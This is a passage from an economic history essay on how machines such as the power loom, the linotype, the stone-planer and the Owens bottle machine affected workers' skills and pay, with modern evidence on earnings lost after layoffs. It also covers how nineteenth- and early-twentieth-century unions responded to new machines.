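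Acemoglu and Johnson explain how output and pay can move in opposite directions. What employers will pay depends much more on marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add, than on average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers. A highly automated factory can have enormous output per worker and gain almost nothing from hiring another. Pay tends to recover if the machines also create new tasks for people, or if cheaper goods make a neighbouring trade grow, as cheap yarn had done for weaving. The power loom did not lead to similar growth, because spinning was already mechanised and clothes were too small a part of household spending for cheaper cloth to create many jobs elsewhere.

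### Why weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory operative earned a quarter more than a handloom weaver, yet there were more weavers than ever, partly because there were few factory jobs to move to. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people that year. Between 1806 and 1820 all the cotton factories together added 36,000 jobs, fewer than the increase in weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson find no other booming industry in Lancashire, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

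The factories that were hiring took on few men. Chapman found that the first power-loom weavers in England and Scotland were nearly all women, helped by children, and that as late as 1824 the only men in most weaving factories ran the dressing machines. So a man whose pay had halved might find that the mill undercutting him would hire his daughter but not him.

Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. A weaver decided when to start and stop, and could work alongside his family. Thompson, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, wrote that entering the mill meant falling "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant". The historian David Landes thought that many weavers refused to exchange their independence for better-paid discipline. This preference was real, but it is an incomplete explanation because it would have mattered little to the many weavers who were never offered factory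 work.

Poverty then made it harder to leave. Weavers could switch to other kinds of cloth, and whole villages moved into linen, but others could not spare the few days needed to learn the work or the 20 shillings needed to refit a loom. A weaver earned that much in a week during the golden age, but at the average pay of 1820 it took nearly two and a half weeks. Some weavers also owed their employers money from advances. Chapman adds that the most alert people left first, while hunger and hopelessness made those who remained less productive.

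Handloom weaving finally shrank quickly, from 188,000 weavers in 1835 to 60,000 in 1845 by Allen's figures. Retirement alone would have removed only about a quarter of them over that decade. Thompson argued that the weavers disappeared because they died, many of them early, and nobody replaced them. Other historians have disputed both his dates and his explanation, and according to the Open University few researchers have searched the archives for evidence of early deaths. The pace of the decline suggests that many weavers eventually found other work, but the counts do not show how much it paid.

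### Pay after a layoff

Economists can answer that question for modern workers using payroll and tax records. They call everyone who loses a job in a mass layoff "displaced", including people whose kind of work continues at other firms. "Laid-off" is a safer word for the people in most studies that use these records, because the records seldom show whether a machine took over the work.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan set the pattern for this research in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986, when the state's steel industry was shrinking. They selected people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left while the firm was cutting its workforce by 30 per cent or more. They compared these workers' pay with that of equally long-serving workers who had kept their jobs.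 Pay would normally have grown over time, so comparing each person's pay before and after would have understated the loss.

Workers' earnings began to slip about three years before the layoff, as firms in trouble cut hours and overtime, and dropped sharply at the layoff itself. Five or six years later, the workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept their jobs. Age and sex made little difference to the loss, while the local job market and the worker's old industry mattered more. Even people who found work at similar firms lost a great deal.

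The design could overstate or understate the earnings lost after a layoff. People who keep the same job for more than a decade are a fortunate group, so comparing laid-off workers with them can make the loss look too large. But Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan left out anyone with no recorded earnings for a whole calendar year, and so missed people who had stopped working altogether or moved out of the state.

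Later studies covered whole countries and longer periods. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American men with at least three years in their jobs for up to twenty years after a mass layoff. The men lost 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent, with losses further in the future given less weight. For somebody who had earned $50,000 a year, the difference is about $70,000.

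*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) used one method to compare how much workers' earnings fell after they lost their jobs in seven European countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job. Losses tended to be smaller in countries that spent more on helping unemployed people into work, although a comparison of seven countries cannot prove that the spending caused this.

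### The well-paying employer and the union wage

Some firms pay more than others for the same kind of worker. Economists measure this employer premium by following people who change jobs. If workers' pay usually rises 10 per cent when they join a firm and falls by as much when they leave, the firm rather than the worker accounts for the difference. A laid-off worker loses the premium and may not find another employer that pays one.

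Bertheau and colleagues attribute between 40 and 95 per cent of the fall in displaced workers' wages to lost employer premiums, depending on the country. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Jörg Heining (2023) also found that moves to lower-paying firms were the key factor in lasting wage losses in Germany.

Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury got a very different answer for Washington State in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2020). They had data on hours as well as earnings, so they could calculate hourly pay, and they found that most of the loss came from lower hourly wages. Lost employer premiums explained only 17 per cent of it. About 70 per cent of the workers had moved to firms that paid the same or higher premiums than their old employer, yet they still took substantial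 pay cuts. More than half of the wage loss came from losing what economists call the match, the extra value a particular person has in a particular job, such as a machinist who knows one plant's equipment well.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between labour markets. The Washington workers also lost their jobs during the Great Recession, while the European studies cover longer periods. The Washington result matters for policy because it implies that a job at another good employer will often not restore a laid-off worker's old wage.

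In these studies, a union wage often shows up as part of the employer premium. Peter Kuhn and Arthur Sweetman (1998), in *Wage Loss Following Displacement*, found that workers who lost union coverage along with the job took larger wage cuts than those who did not. But the union premium is too small to account for all the Pennsylvania losses. Losing even a 20 per cent premium would cut a worker's pay by only 17 per cent, and the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania lost 25 per cent. The rest must have other causes, such as lost seniority, skills that only the old employer needed, or time out of work.

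### When technology is the cause

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska examined whether laid-off workers lose more earnings when technology has changed the skills required across their occupation. They used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's requirements had changed, and compared laid-off workers from occupations that had changed a lot with those from occupations that had changed little. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the average fall in earnings after a job loss. Workers who lacked the new skills moved into lower-paying occupations that still used their old ones, much as displaced telephone operators had moved into lower-paying occupations.

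That result concerns people who had already lost their jobs. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, examines how many people lose their jobs when a firm automates. It uses Dutch records of firms' spending on automation and follows employees who had been at the firm for at least three years. After a large burst of spending, more of these employees left than at comparable firms. Over five years, the average loss per employee was about a tenth of one year's earnings, and older workers lost more. Nearly all of the loss came from days without work rather than lower daily pay. The average is small because it includes the large majority who stayed. The firms had also chosen to automate, often while they were growing, and a growing firm can find other work for people more easily than a failing one.

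In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Per-Anders Edin and colleagues (2023) studied whole occupations rather than firms. They took Swedes who were working in the mid-1980s in occupations that later shrank, and compared their total earnings from 1986 to 2013 with those of similar people in other occupations. The decline cost them 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings on average, or about seven to seventeen months' pay over the 28 years.

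The Swedish losses are smaller than the 25 per cent in Pennsylvania because the Swedish average covers everyone who started in a shrinking occupation, including people who retired or moved to a better job before it contracted. Pennsylvania's figure covers only people whose jobs ended. Swedish occupations also shrank over decades, in a country where laid-off workers do comparatively well. The Swedish losses were considerably larger for people who had been among the lowest earners in their occupation at the start.

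## What decides whether a machine destroys a skill

Workers in Sweden's shrinking occupations lost far less than the handloom weavers did. Barnett tried to explain such differences by comparing four machines introduced into strongly unionised American trades between the 1880s and the First World War: the linotype, the stone-planer, and the semi-automatic and automatic bottle machines.

Barnett counted a loss of skill even where nobody lost a job. He valued a trade's skill as the sum of the premiums over unskilled pay that its workers could expect for the rest of their careers, with later premiums counting for less. By his measure, a machine destroys skill when it removes any part of that sum. A bottle blower who becomes a labourer loses the whole premium, and one who keeps blowing for lower pay loses part of it. The premium resembles a rent, except that Barnett measured it against unskilled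 pay instead of pay in the worker's next best job.

### Counting the compositors

The linotype cast whole lines of metal type as an operator typed at a keyboard. Barnett estimated how many hand compositors it could have replaced in the United States and Canada by January 1904. Manufacturers had built 8,618 linotypes, but about 500 had gone abroad and fire or other damage had put about as many out of use, leaving roughly 7,500 at work. An operator set at least 4,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's unit for measuring type) and a hand compositor set at most 1,000, so one machine did the work of four people.

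Two adjustments follow. Many offices ran their machines for more than one shift, so there were about one and a half operators for every machine. Operators also worked about eight hours a day, where hand compositors had worked ten, which takes off 20 per cent:

7,500 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 36,000

The figure of 36,000 is the potential displacement, the number of hand compositors whose work the machines could do. It does not subtract the roughly 11,000 operators the machines needed, and employers almost always hired printers for those jobs. Even if the amount of printing had not grown, about 25,000 compositors would have had to leave the trade.

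Fewer printing jobs disappeared than might be expected from the linotype's speed. In 1895 the secretary of the New York printers' union reported on 15 offices that had installed 293 linotypes. The number of printers they employed fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 544, or fewer than two for each machine. Between 300 and 400 printers ran the linotypes, each setting an average of 3,445 ems an hour, and could do the work of 1,000 to 1,400 hand compositors in the same hours. The offices could therefore have done the same work with 700 to 1,000 fewer people. Shorter hours and extra typesetting probably account for most of the difference.

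The extra typesetting began almost at once. Most publishers with linotypes stopped filling columns with "plate matter", ready-made plates of text that they had bought from outside to save money. Editors became more willing to discard stories already in type. From about 1897, competition between publishers led to larger newspapers, and the output of books and commercial printing grew enormously. Barnett judged that this growth more than made up for the labour the machines saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers that had installed linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

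Compositors were lucky that newspapers grew by adding pages, because somebody had to set each one. Setting a page takes the same work whether the newspaper prints a thousand copies or a hundred thousand. If publishers had instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the extra work would have gone to the people who ran the presses.

The New York figures probably miss some of the losses, because they count the 396 substitutes who filled in for absent printers before the machines came, but not how many of them still found work afterwards. Unemployment among printers was severe from 1894 to 1896, when a business depression coincided with the fastest installation of linotypes. Most of those who never got their jobs back were older men who had specialised in plain text and could not work the keyboard fast enough. Some moved to small towns where printers still set type by hand.

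### The five factors

Barnett concluded that five things determine how much skill a machine destroys: how much labor it can displace, how fast it spreads, how much demand for the product grows, how mobile the workers are, and how useful the old skill is in the new process. He treated the unions' policies separately.

Displacing power is the number of hand workers whose output one machine operator can match. Barnett put it at four for the linotype and the semi-automatic bottle machine, eight for the stone-planer and eighteen for the Owens automatic bottle machine. These figures describe mature machines. On the early semi-automatics, two operators made 4,300 quart jars a day while three hand blowers made 3,600, so each operator matched fewer than two blowers.

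Barnett found little sign that manufacturers were cautious about adopting machines. Earlier economists had expected machines to spread slowly, largely because they thought most manufacturers were cautious. But the stone-planer took about seven years to spread through its trade and the linotype no more than ten. Delays came from the time engineers needed to improve a machine and adapt it to each product, and sometimes from patent owners who restricted its use.

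Slow adoption does not necessarily save a skill. A factory usually converted a whole department at once, so its hand workers had to find another place immediately. If they could not, a slow transition only changed who lost. Older workers kept their trade for longer, while newcomers spent years learning one that was about to disappear. Employers in the bottle trade had a strong reason to keep recruiting, because an apprentice with one year's experience made about as many bottles as a fully trained blower for half the piece rate. Slow adoption did protect English bootmakers, because few young people were entering their trade.

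Workers' mobility therefore matters as much as time. Many fruit-jar blowers could not make a good beer bottle. The glass factories were also scattered, so changing employers often meant selling a house and leaving relatives. Manufacturers complained of a shortage of hand blowers even in the years when the most blowers were losing their jobs. The stone-planer moved much of the remaining hand cutting to the quarries, especially those around Bedford, Indiana. Too few experienced cutters followed the work there, so newcomers entered the trade at the quarries while stonecutters elsewhere were losing their jobs.

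A skill can survive in the work around a machine or in running it. Printers still did the proofreading and page make-up after the linotype arrived, and larger newspapers needed more of both. Operating the linotype also used nearly everything a hand compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the type case. Some employers tried unskilled operators and gave up. Non-union offices also hired printers, though no union rule required it, which is good evidence that printers were worth their pay.

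The linotype's high cost strengthened the case for skilled operators, because faster workers spread that cost over more type. Suppose the machine costs $4 a day in interest, rent and power. A printer who earns $4 a day sets 32,000 ems on it, at a total cost of 25 cents per thousand. A novice who earns $2 a day sets 20,000, at 30 cents per thousand. If the machine were free, the novice would be cheaper, at 10 cents against 12.5.

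### When cheaper goods fail to save the jobs

If one worker can do what four did before, sales must quadruple to keep all four employed. Whether they do depends partly on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Many nineteenth-century economists assumed that lower prices would usually raise sales enough to protect the workers. Barnett objected that the price always falls by a smaller percentage than the labour cost, because the manufacturer still has to pay for materials and the machine.

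Lower bottle prices barely affected sales, because a bottle is a small part of the cost of the beer or medicine inside it. In 1904 semi-automatic machines made only milk jars, fruit jars and wide-mouthed food containers. Barnett's production figures show that output of those three kinds grew by 48 per cent between 1899 and 1904, while output of the kinds still blown entirely by hand grew by 55 per cent. If the machines had caused the boom, the kinds they made should have grown faster. Blowers kept their jobs because the public wanted more bottles of every sort.

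Stonecutters were less fortunate. The price of Bedford limestone, set in place in Chicago, fell from $1.85 per cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.13 in 1913. Yet Barnett thought the country probably produced less exterior building stone in 1915 than in 1900, because builders were turning to concrete and terracotta. He also believed that stone would have lost even more of the market without the planer. The lower price may therefore have kept demand higher than it would otherwise have been, even though demand did not grow, so comparing sales at two dates cannot measure elasticity.

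About 1,000 planers were in use in 1915, and each did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. Barnett estimated that planers, pneumatic tools and diamond saws together did the work of at least 10,000 hand cutters, in a trade that had numbered between 20,000 and 25,000 in 1900. With no growth to absorb the displaced cutters, about half the stonecutters had left the trade.

### The Owens machine

The Owens machine drew molten glass from the furnace by suction and finished the bottle without a skilled worker. In 1906 its makers put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 for hand-blown ones. The attendant had no influence on the machine's speed, so the employer gained nothing from a blower's skill. Attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while blowers earned about $7 a day.

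By 1917 one Owens machine could match 54 hand blowers over a full day, which fits a displacing power of eighteen if one attendant worked each of three shifts. The country had 200 of these machines, which Barnett equated to about 10,000 blowers, more than the 9,000 working in 1905. Union factories employed 9,627 skilled workers and apprentices in 1907 and about 4,000 in 1917. Nearly all the losses came in two waves. About 2,600 jobs disappeared between 1907 and 1909, when the machine was taking over heavy bottles and trade was depressed. Another 3,700 disappeared between 1913 and 1917, after engineers had adapted the machine to small, light bottles such as medicine bottles.

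These losses happened while American output of bottles and jars doubled, from about 12 million gross in 1904 to an estimated 24 million in 1917. The remaining blowers' average pay dropped from about $7 a day to about $6, while union wage rates in general rose by 27 per cent, so they earned roughly a third less than if their pay had kept pace. Under Barnett's definition, this relative loss of pay counts as destroyed skill, even though the men were still blowing glass.

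Semi-automatic machines caused part of the fall in skilled jobs. In 1905 the industry made about 12 million gross of bottles with 10,000 skilled workers and apprentices. In 1917 some 4,000 blowers and semi-automatic operators made about as many, and Owens machines made the rest, nearly half of the total. At those workers' rate, 8,000 could have made the entire 1917 output without any Owens machines. On this rough reckoning, better semi-automatics removed about 2,000 of the 6,000 lost jobs and the Owens machine about 4,000. These shares are uncertain, since semi-automatics might have improved more slowly without competition from the Owens machine.

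| Machine and period | Displacing power | Use for the old skill | Output of the product | Potential displacement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, 1887–1903 | 4 | Nearly all of it | Grew strongly, largely because of the machine | 36,000 | Few left for good, mostly older men |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine, 1898–1905 | 4 (under 2 at first) | Some | Grew by about half, for other reasons | 1,500 | Almost nobody left |
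| Stone-planer, 1900–1915 | 8 | Some, but few cutters ran planers | Probably fell | 7,000–8,000 | With other new tools, about half the trade left |
| Owens bottle machine, 1905–1917 | 18 | None | Doubled, for other reasons | About 10,000 | Skilled union workforce fell by about 5,600 |

An automatic machine could still provide jobs for some displaced workers. The "feed and flow" devices that spread after 1917 also ran at their own speed, but they needed more attention than the Owens machine. By then a blower earned about twice as much as an unskilled labourer, down from three or four times as much in 1905. Employers were willing to pay a little extra for his experience, and he was willing to accept less than before. About a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic operators of 1917 moved to these devices, at wages not far above a labourer's.

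### How much four cases can prove

Barnett thought that the machine usually decided the outcome. Displacing power and speed of adaptation can be tiny or enormous, while demand and mobility vary less. His four cases fit this view, but they are too few to separate the effects of five factors. Ranking the machines by displacing power alone already gives the right order of harm, so although the other factors help explain each case, the comparison cannot show how much any of them contributed.

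He also judged the factors after he knew what had happened. In 1905 the bottle blowers' president, Denis Hayes, believed that the Owens machine could make only heavy bottles. Two years later blowers were so scarce that employers obtained an increase in the number of apprentices. Hayes knew the trade as well as anybody and could see the machine's displacing power and his members' skills, but he could not foresee how far engineers would extend its range. Anyone who uses the five factors to forecast has to make the same guess about a new machine.

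The choice of dates also affects the results, because a machine that displaces few workers at first may displace many later. Barnett ended his study of the early semi-automatic machine in 1905, after seven years, when it had displaced almost nobody. Later versions, which could make narrow-necked bottles and needed only one operator, replaced many hand blowers.

Estimates of potential displacement depend on which year's output they use, as Jerome (1934) showed in *The Effects of Mechanization* with an imaginary industry. It employs 100 workers to make 1,000 units in 1927, and 150 to make 6,000 in 1929. Making the 1929 output by the 1927 method would have taken 600 workers, so by this measure the new method displaced 450. Making the 1927 output by the new method would have taken 25 workers, so by this measure it displaced 75. But employment rose by 50. Barnett's figure of 36,000 compositors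 is an estimate of the first, larger kind, since it counts newspaper pages that nobody would have paid to set by hand.

Jerome also gathered reports from factories in the 1920s, and they suggest that Barnett's machines were unusual. In 69 of 114 labour-saving changes, the grade of operating labour stayed the same. In 31 changes that mechanised the moving of materials, the number of unskilled workers fell from 523 to 64, while the number of skilled workers rose from seven to nine. But in 45 changes to the production work itself, the number of skilled workers fell from 231 to eight, although most of that loss happened in foundries. Jerome relied on factory executives, who may have had a flattering view of their own changes.

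Jerome described the stone-planer and the bottle machines as classic cases of a machine replacing a handicraft directly. Many of the factories he surveyed had already mechanised, and new machines there often replaced older ones. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, studied the earlier shift from handicraft to machines using much broader evidence, an 1899 government survey that compared hand and machine production. They found that adopting powered machinery caused de-skilling, as less skilled operatives took over from craft workers. Their result supports Barnett's account of the direction of change in that period, but not his ranking of the causes.

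### Demand over the life of an industry

Later economists have explained why the same kind of improvement can create jobs in one period and destroy them in another. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, begins with a simple model in which employment equals the amount sold divided by output per worker. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, a one per cent rise in output per worker cuts the price by one per cent. Sales then rise by *e* per cent, where *e* is the elasticity of demand, so employment changes by *e* − 1 per cent. It grows if *e* is above one and shrinks if *e* is below one.

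Barnett's objection about materials and machinery makes the condition stricter. If wages are only a share *s* of the price, a 1 per cent cut in labour per unit lowers the price by *s* per cent, and employment changes by *s* × *e* − 1 per cent. Employment then grows only if the elasticity exceeds 1/*s*, which is two where wages are half the price and four where they are a quarter. As machines reduce labour's share of the cost, customers must respond more strongly to each further improvement for the same number of people to stay employed.

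Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. People will pay a high price for the cloth in a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most people have many uses for it that they cannot afford, so a lower price increases demand a lot. Once they have nearly all the cloth they want, a further price cut increases sales only a little.

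American cotton cloth followed this course. During the nineteenth century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. By 1958 demand was close to its limit. The number of production workers weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 that year to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Bessen finds the same rise and fall in steel and car employment, and other researchers have found it in manufacturing more generally.

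The model explains how many people an industry employs but not whether their skill keeps its value. The British cotton industry was growing quickly when handloom weavers' pay collapsed. Growing demand saved American compositors because the linotype still required their knowledge.

### New tasks and the people who get them

Economists such as Acemoglu now think of production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, but new technology also creates tasks that people do better. Jerome recorded one important kind, machine repair, in 88 American factories with 42,348 workers. Repairers were about 4 per cent of the workforce but roughly 15 per cent of the skilled workers, and their jobs barely existed before factories had machines.

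New tasks can appear in other occupations, as they did for young women in American cities after telephone exchanges changed to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the growth of office and restaurant work there as "reinstating demand", meaning that employers found other uses for the kind of labour automation had displaced. The displaced operators benefited much less.

Estimates for whole industries do not show who gets the new work. Jerome cites David Weintraub's calculation that higher output per worker between 1920 and 1929 made 32 of every 100 American manufacturing workers unnecessary, while growth in production created work for 27. When business was good, the process took about a year and a half. Jerome warned that the 27 were not necessarily among the 32. A new task preserves an old skill only if the displaced worker can do it, can reach it and is hired for it.

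## How early unions responded to new machines

Barnett sorted the responses of the printers', stonecutters' and two glass workers' unions into five policies: stopping the machine, cutting hand workers' pay to compete with it, claiming the right to run it, admitting fewer newcomers to the trade, and sharing out the remaining hand work.

### Stopping the machine

When a machine is new, nobody knows which union members will lose their jobs. Blocking it is the only policy that gives them all hope of keeping their jobs, so members often favour it even when their leaders expect it to fail.

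The Luddites, the best-known example, were English textile workers who broke machines at night from 1811 to 1816, mainly knitting frames in the Midlands, finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. Unions were illegal, so workers could not openly bargain or strike. The Midlands knitting frame was a design more than two centuries old, and the knitters objected mainly to low pay and shoddy work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Denis Hayes, president of the bottle blowers' union, said in 1905 that English workers had fought machinery "always to their own disaster".

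American stonecutters could organise openly, and in Chicago they stopped the use of stone-planers for a time. In 1896 they won a strike to limit planers to eight hours a day, and the contractors bought more planers. In 1898 they demanded four hand cutters for every planer and settled for two. In June 1899 they refused to work in any yard that used planers, which left machinery worth more than $100,000 idle. The ban ended with a strike across the building trades in 1900, during which the contractors set up a rival union that accepted unrestricted use of machinery.

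The national stonecutters' union was too poor to pay for long strikes. In 1900 it tried instead to keep planed stone out of cities that had no planing machines. This set members against one another, because branches near the quarries depended on shipping stone. Some branches finished the forbidden orders and later said they had not known where the stone was going. Bricklayers, who disputed the stonecutters' right to set stone in walls, were usually willing to lay the planed stone.

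The union dropped the rule in 1908. By then a national contractors' association was spreading the rival union from city to city by bringing in its members and locking out the local stonecutters, who had to change unions or move away. In the 1913 peace agreement, the old union gave up control of planers and stone shipments almost everywhere.

One important exception was St Louis, where stonecutters kept planers out from 1900 to 1915 because the other building unions made it hard for contractors to use planed stone. Barnett thought resistance could work for a while if the machine saved little labour and the union controlled the workers who had to handle the machine's output. A union could use the delay to let its trade shrink gradually, but neither of the national unions that resisted did so.

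By resisting the planers, the stonecutters also lost a chance to run them. Until 1902 their national union hoped to get rid of the machines and took little interest in who operated them. When it did claim the work, contractors had already trained labourers to run the planers and saw no reason to replace them with more expensive stonecutters. However, there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters, so an earlier claim would have saved few jobs.

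The Flint Glass Workers tried to remove the advantage of a new machine instead of banning it. In the early 1890s a Pittsburgh manufacturer, D. C. Ripley, began making small jars on a machine that pressed and blew the glass. The union's president thought a team could make 4,000 two-ounce bottles a day on it, but he insisted on a limit based on what hand blowers made, which would have kept the labour cost per bottle the same as for hand blowing. Ripley stopped making the jars himself and licensed other manufacturers, who all used non-union workers. He later testified that licensees had to "first rid themselves of the domination of the union". By 1895 the president had decided that his members should run the machines, but non-union factories already had a head start.

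### Cutting the pay for hand work

Employers have less reason to buy a machine if hand workers accept lower pay, and falling pay probably did slow the spread of the power loom in Britain. But it is hard to know how large a cut would be enough. In 1894 William Prescott, president of the printers' union, estimated that hand compositors would need to take pay cuts of 40 to 60 per cent to compete with the linotype. He told them they could live better in almost any unskilled job.

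Some displaced compositors still competed by forming partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers at the old rate. They had to pay for their own rent, fuel and type, which amounted to a pay cut.

In 1898 the bottle blowers cut the price they charged for blowing fruit jars by 45 per cent, after a leading manufacturer started one of his factories with non-union men. He installed machines the next year.

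In 1909 the factories that still used hand blowers demanded a 50 per cent cut in the blowers' rates for all bottles, including kinds that the Owens machine could not yet make. They argued that high hand wages let an imperfect machine run at a profit while its makers improved it, and that lower wages would make the makers abandon it. Allen's explanation of the power loom rests on similar reasoning. But 46 Owens machines were already at work, so the factories' argument came too late for heavy bottles. It was more plausible for small bottles. The union refused to cut the rates for those, and by 1915 the Owens machine was making them too.

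The blowers accepted a 20 per cent cut in the rates for beer bottles and several other heavy kinds. In 1912 they took another 20 per cent off the rates for everything the machine was making, which left the price for blowing a beer bottle at 64 per cent of its 1908 level. In 1914 they cut the rates for small bottles by 20 per cent.

Figures in *The Passing of the Glass Blower* (Wheeler, 1911) help explain why the wage cuts saved so little. Wheeler was a member of the union and wrote for a socialist magazine. Even after the first cut, the labour for a gross of pint beer bottles cost about $1.15 by hand and 11 cents on an Owens machine. The machine's users also had to pay for the equipment and a royalty to the Owens Company on every gross. According to Wheeler, the company responded to the wage cut by reducing its royalties by 37 per cent. (He dates the wage cut to 1908, a year earlier than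 Barnett does.) The company had already paid for the invention, so it could lower the royalty a long way and still profit from each bottle, while the blowers had to live on their rates.

Hayes had argued since 1905 that no wage cut could stop the machine. He accepted cuts because about 3,000 hand blowers were out of work and the employers were threatening to abandon the annual conference that set pay and rules for the whole industry. The cuts kept some hand factories open a little longer, especially those close to their customers. Barnett doubted the cuts served any economic purpose, but thought they helped to keep the union together and the employers negotiating.

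### Claiming the right to run the machine

The printers' union responded to the linotype before it was widespread. In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running in the United States and Canada, the International Typographical Union advised its local unions to recognise the machines and seek hand compositors' pay for members who ran them. Many members were reluctant to learn to use the machines, and in 1890 the union had to urge them to do so.

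The next year the Indianapolis local sent two members to New York to watch linotypes at work. They reported that operators averaged 3,000 ems an hour and might reach 4,000, and they recommended a shorter working day and wages paid by time. Hand compositors on newspapers had nearly always earned a fixed sum per thousand ems, but nobody could set a fair price for work on a machine whose output was still rising. The union also argued that the machine was more exhausting than setting type by hand. Its 1891 convention required time wages and a maximum of eight hours. It repealed these rules in 1893 because the locals wanted to set their own terms, but most local agreements kept both.

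The union reserved the machines for journeymen, printers who had finished their apprenticeship. Apprentices had always done any work in a printing office, and they learned the keyboard faster than older men, but the union wanted to save the machine jobs for compositors who would otherwise have to leave the trade. In 1893 it let apprentices run the machines in their final year, but it withdrew most of this concession a year later as more compositors lost their jobs. It waited until 1903, when most displaced men had found a place or left the trade, to let employers use the type that apprentices set in their last three months.

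New operators set little type in their first few weeks, so an employer might prefer to hire an expert from another city. Local unions therefore negotiated "learners' scales", lower rates of pay for a limited training period. Several larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Most employers agreed to keep their existing compositors and train them.

By 1904 machine operators in the ten largest American cities earned about as much in eight hours as hand compositors had earned in ten, and many earned more than the union minimum. Of 1,536 local pay scales, 68 per cent set a week of 48 hours or less. Newspaper publishers had not resisted the shorter day very hard, because they needed many operators in the last few hours before printing and cheaper composition let them hire more people for shorter shifts. But nearly two-thirds of the scales in book and job offices, which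 had no nightly deadline, also set 48 hours or less, so the publishers' needs only partly explain the shorter hours.

The printers were less successful at controlling the pace of work. At various times the union banned output targets, bonuses and speed contests, and in 1902 it advised locals to define a fair day's work. Newspapers set targets anyway, and the union gave up most of these rules within a year or so.

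The bottle blowers followed a similar policy with the semi-automatic machine. In 1897 Hayes told Ball Brothers, the largest maker of fruit jars, that the union would not interfere with the company's machines but expected the company to hire union labour and give blowers preference. Some ninety blowers went to work on the machines in September 1898, for perhaps half their old pay.

The union's dispute with the Flint Glass Workers kept those rates down, because an employer could play one union off against the other. The Flints used their own factory in Summitville, Indiana, to train bottle blowers who could replace the other union's members in a strike. The factory burned down in 1903, and they decided not to rebuild it. By 1905 better machines and more experience had raised operators' pay to the average for hand blowers. The blowers never seriously claimed the jobs on the Owens machine, which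 were few and paid a labourer's wage.

### Union strength or useful skill

The printers did much better than the other trades, and people disagreed about why. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, told a government commission that the trade had avoided disaster because employers had to deal with its union. An organiser for the federation said that without the union, typists would be running the linotypes. The labour economist John R. Commons made a similar argument in 1906. He thought a girl could learn the machine in three months, whereas boys had served three years to learn the trade, and that only the union had prevented a switch from one to the other. If Gompers and Commons were right, any sufficiently strong union could do what the printers did.

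Barnett thought that employers would have chosen printers to run the linotype even without a union rule. He noted that non-union offices did so, and that printers ran the machine in every other country that adopted it. He expected any rule that made employers pay for useless skill to weaken as non-union offices undercut union ones, but the union's share of male operators rose from 92 per cent in 1901 to about 94 per cent in 1904. He thought the union's real achievement was to give its members a chance to show that they were worth their pay. Other unions could copy the printers only if the new machine needed their members' skill.

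The best evidence for the other side comes from Toronto. *Defending "The Art Preservative"* (Burr, 1993) describes four firms there that put women on typesetting machines at lower pay between 1892 and 1895. The *News* locked out its compositors in October 1892 and replaced them with non-union operators, some of them women. The union won that dispute and two others, at firms that supplied ready-made columns to newspapers. It lost at the *Canada Presbyterian*, a religious weekly, where 22 union men walked out and never got their jobs back.

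These employers evidently thought cheaper operators would be profitable. We can't tell from the disputes whether they were right, because Burr gives no figures for how much type the women set. An employer might have given in because the union was hurting the business, because the new operators were slow, or both. Under the settlement at the *News*, union men had six weeks to reach 2,000 ems an hour, but nobody recorded whether the women could have done the same.

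Burr also reproduces the union's 1901 count of operators. Women were 2.5 per cent of the union operators but 15 per cent of the non-union ones, which suggests that the union did keep women away from the machines. But 15 per cent was also roughly women's share of all American printers and compositors in 1900, so non-union offices had not turned the linotype into women's work. The comparison is rough because the union's officials missed some non-union operators.

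The dispute is difficult partly because it combines the questions of whether operators needed a printer's training and whether they had to be men. Barnett noticed that women made up a smaller share of operators than of printers, and took this as a sign that employers were not replacing men with cheaper labour. Burr attributes women's smaller share to exclusion. A printer testified in 1887 that Toronto employers put women straight to setting type, without the years of training that boys received. If few women could become trained printers, a preference for trained printers would keep most women out even without a union rule.

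Male hand typesetters in Canada saw women, like apprentices and machines, as a threat to their trade (Pelletier, 2026, *neither boy nor man*). When the Toronto Type Foundry's compositors struck in 1895, one union member, Margaret Aitken, stayed at work. She told the union that, as a woman, she could not find another job as easily as a man, but the union expelled her.

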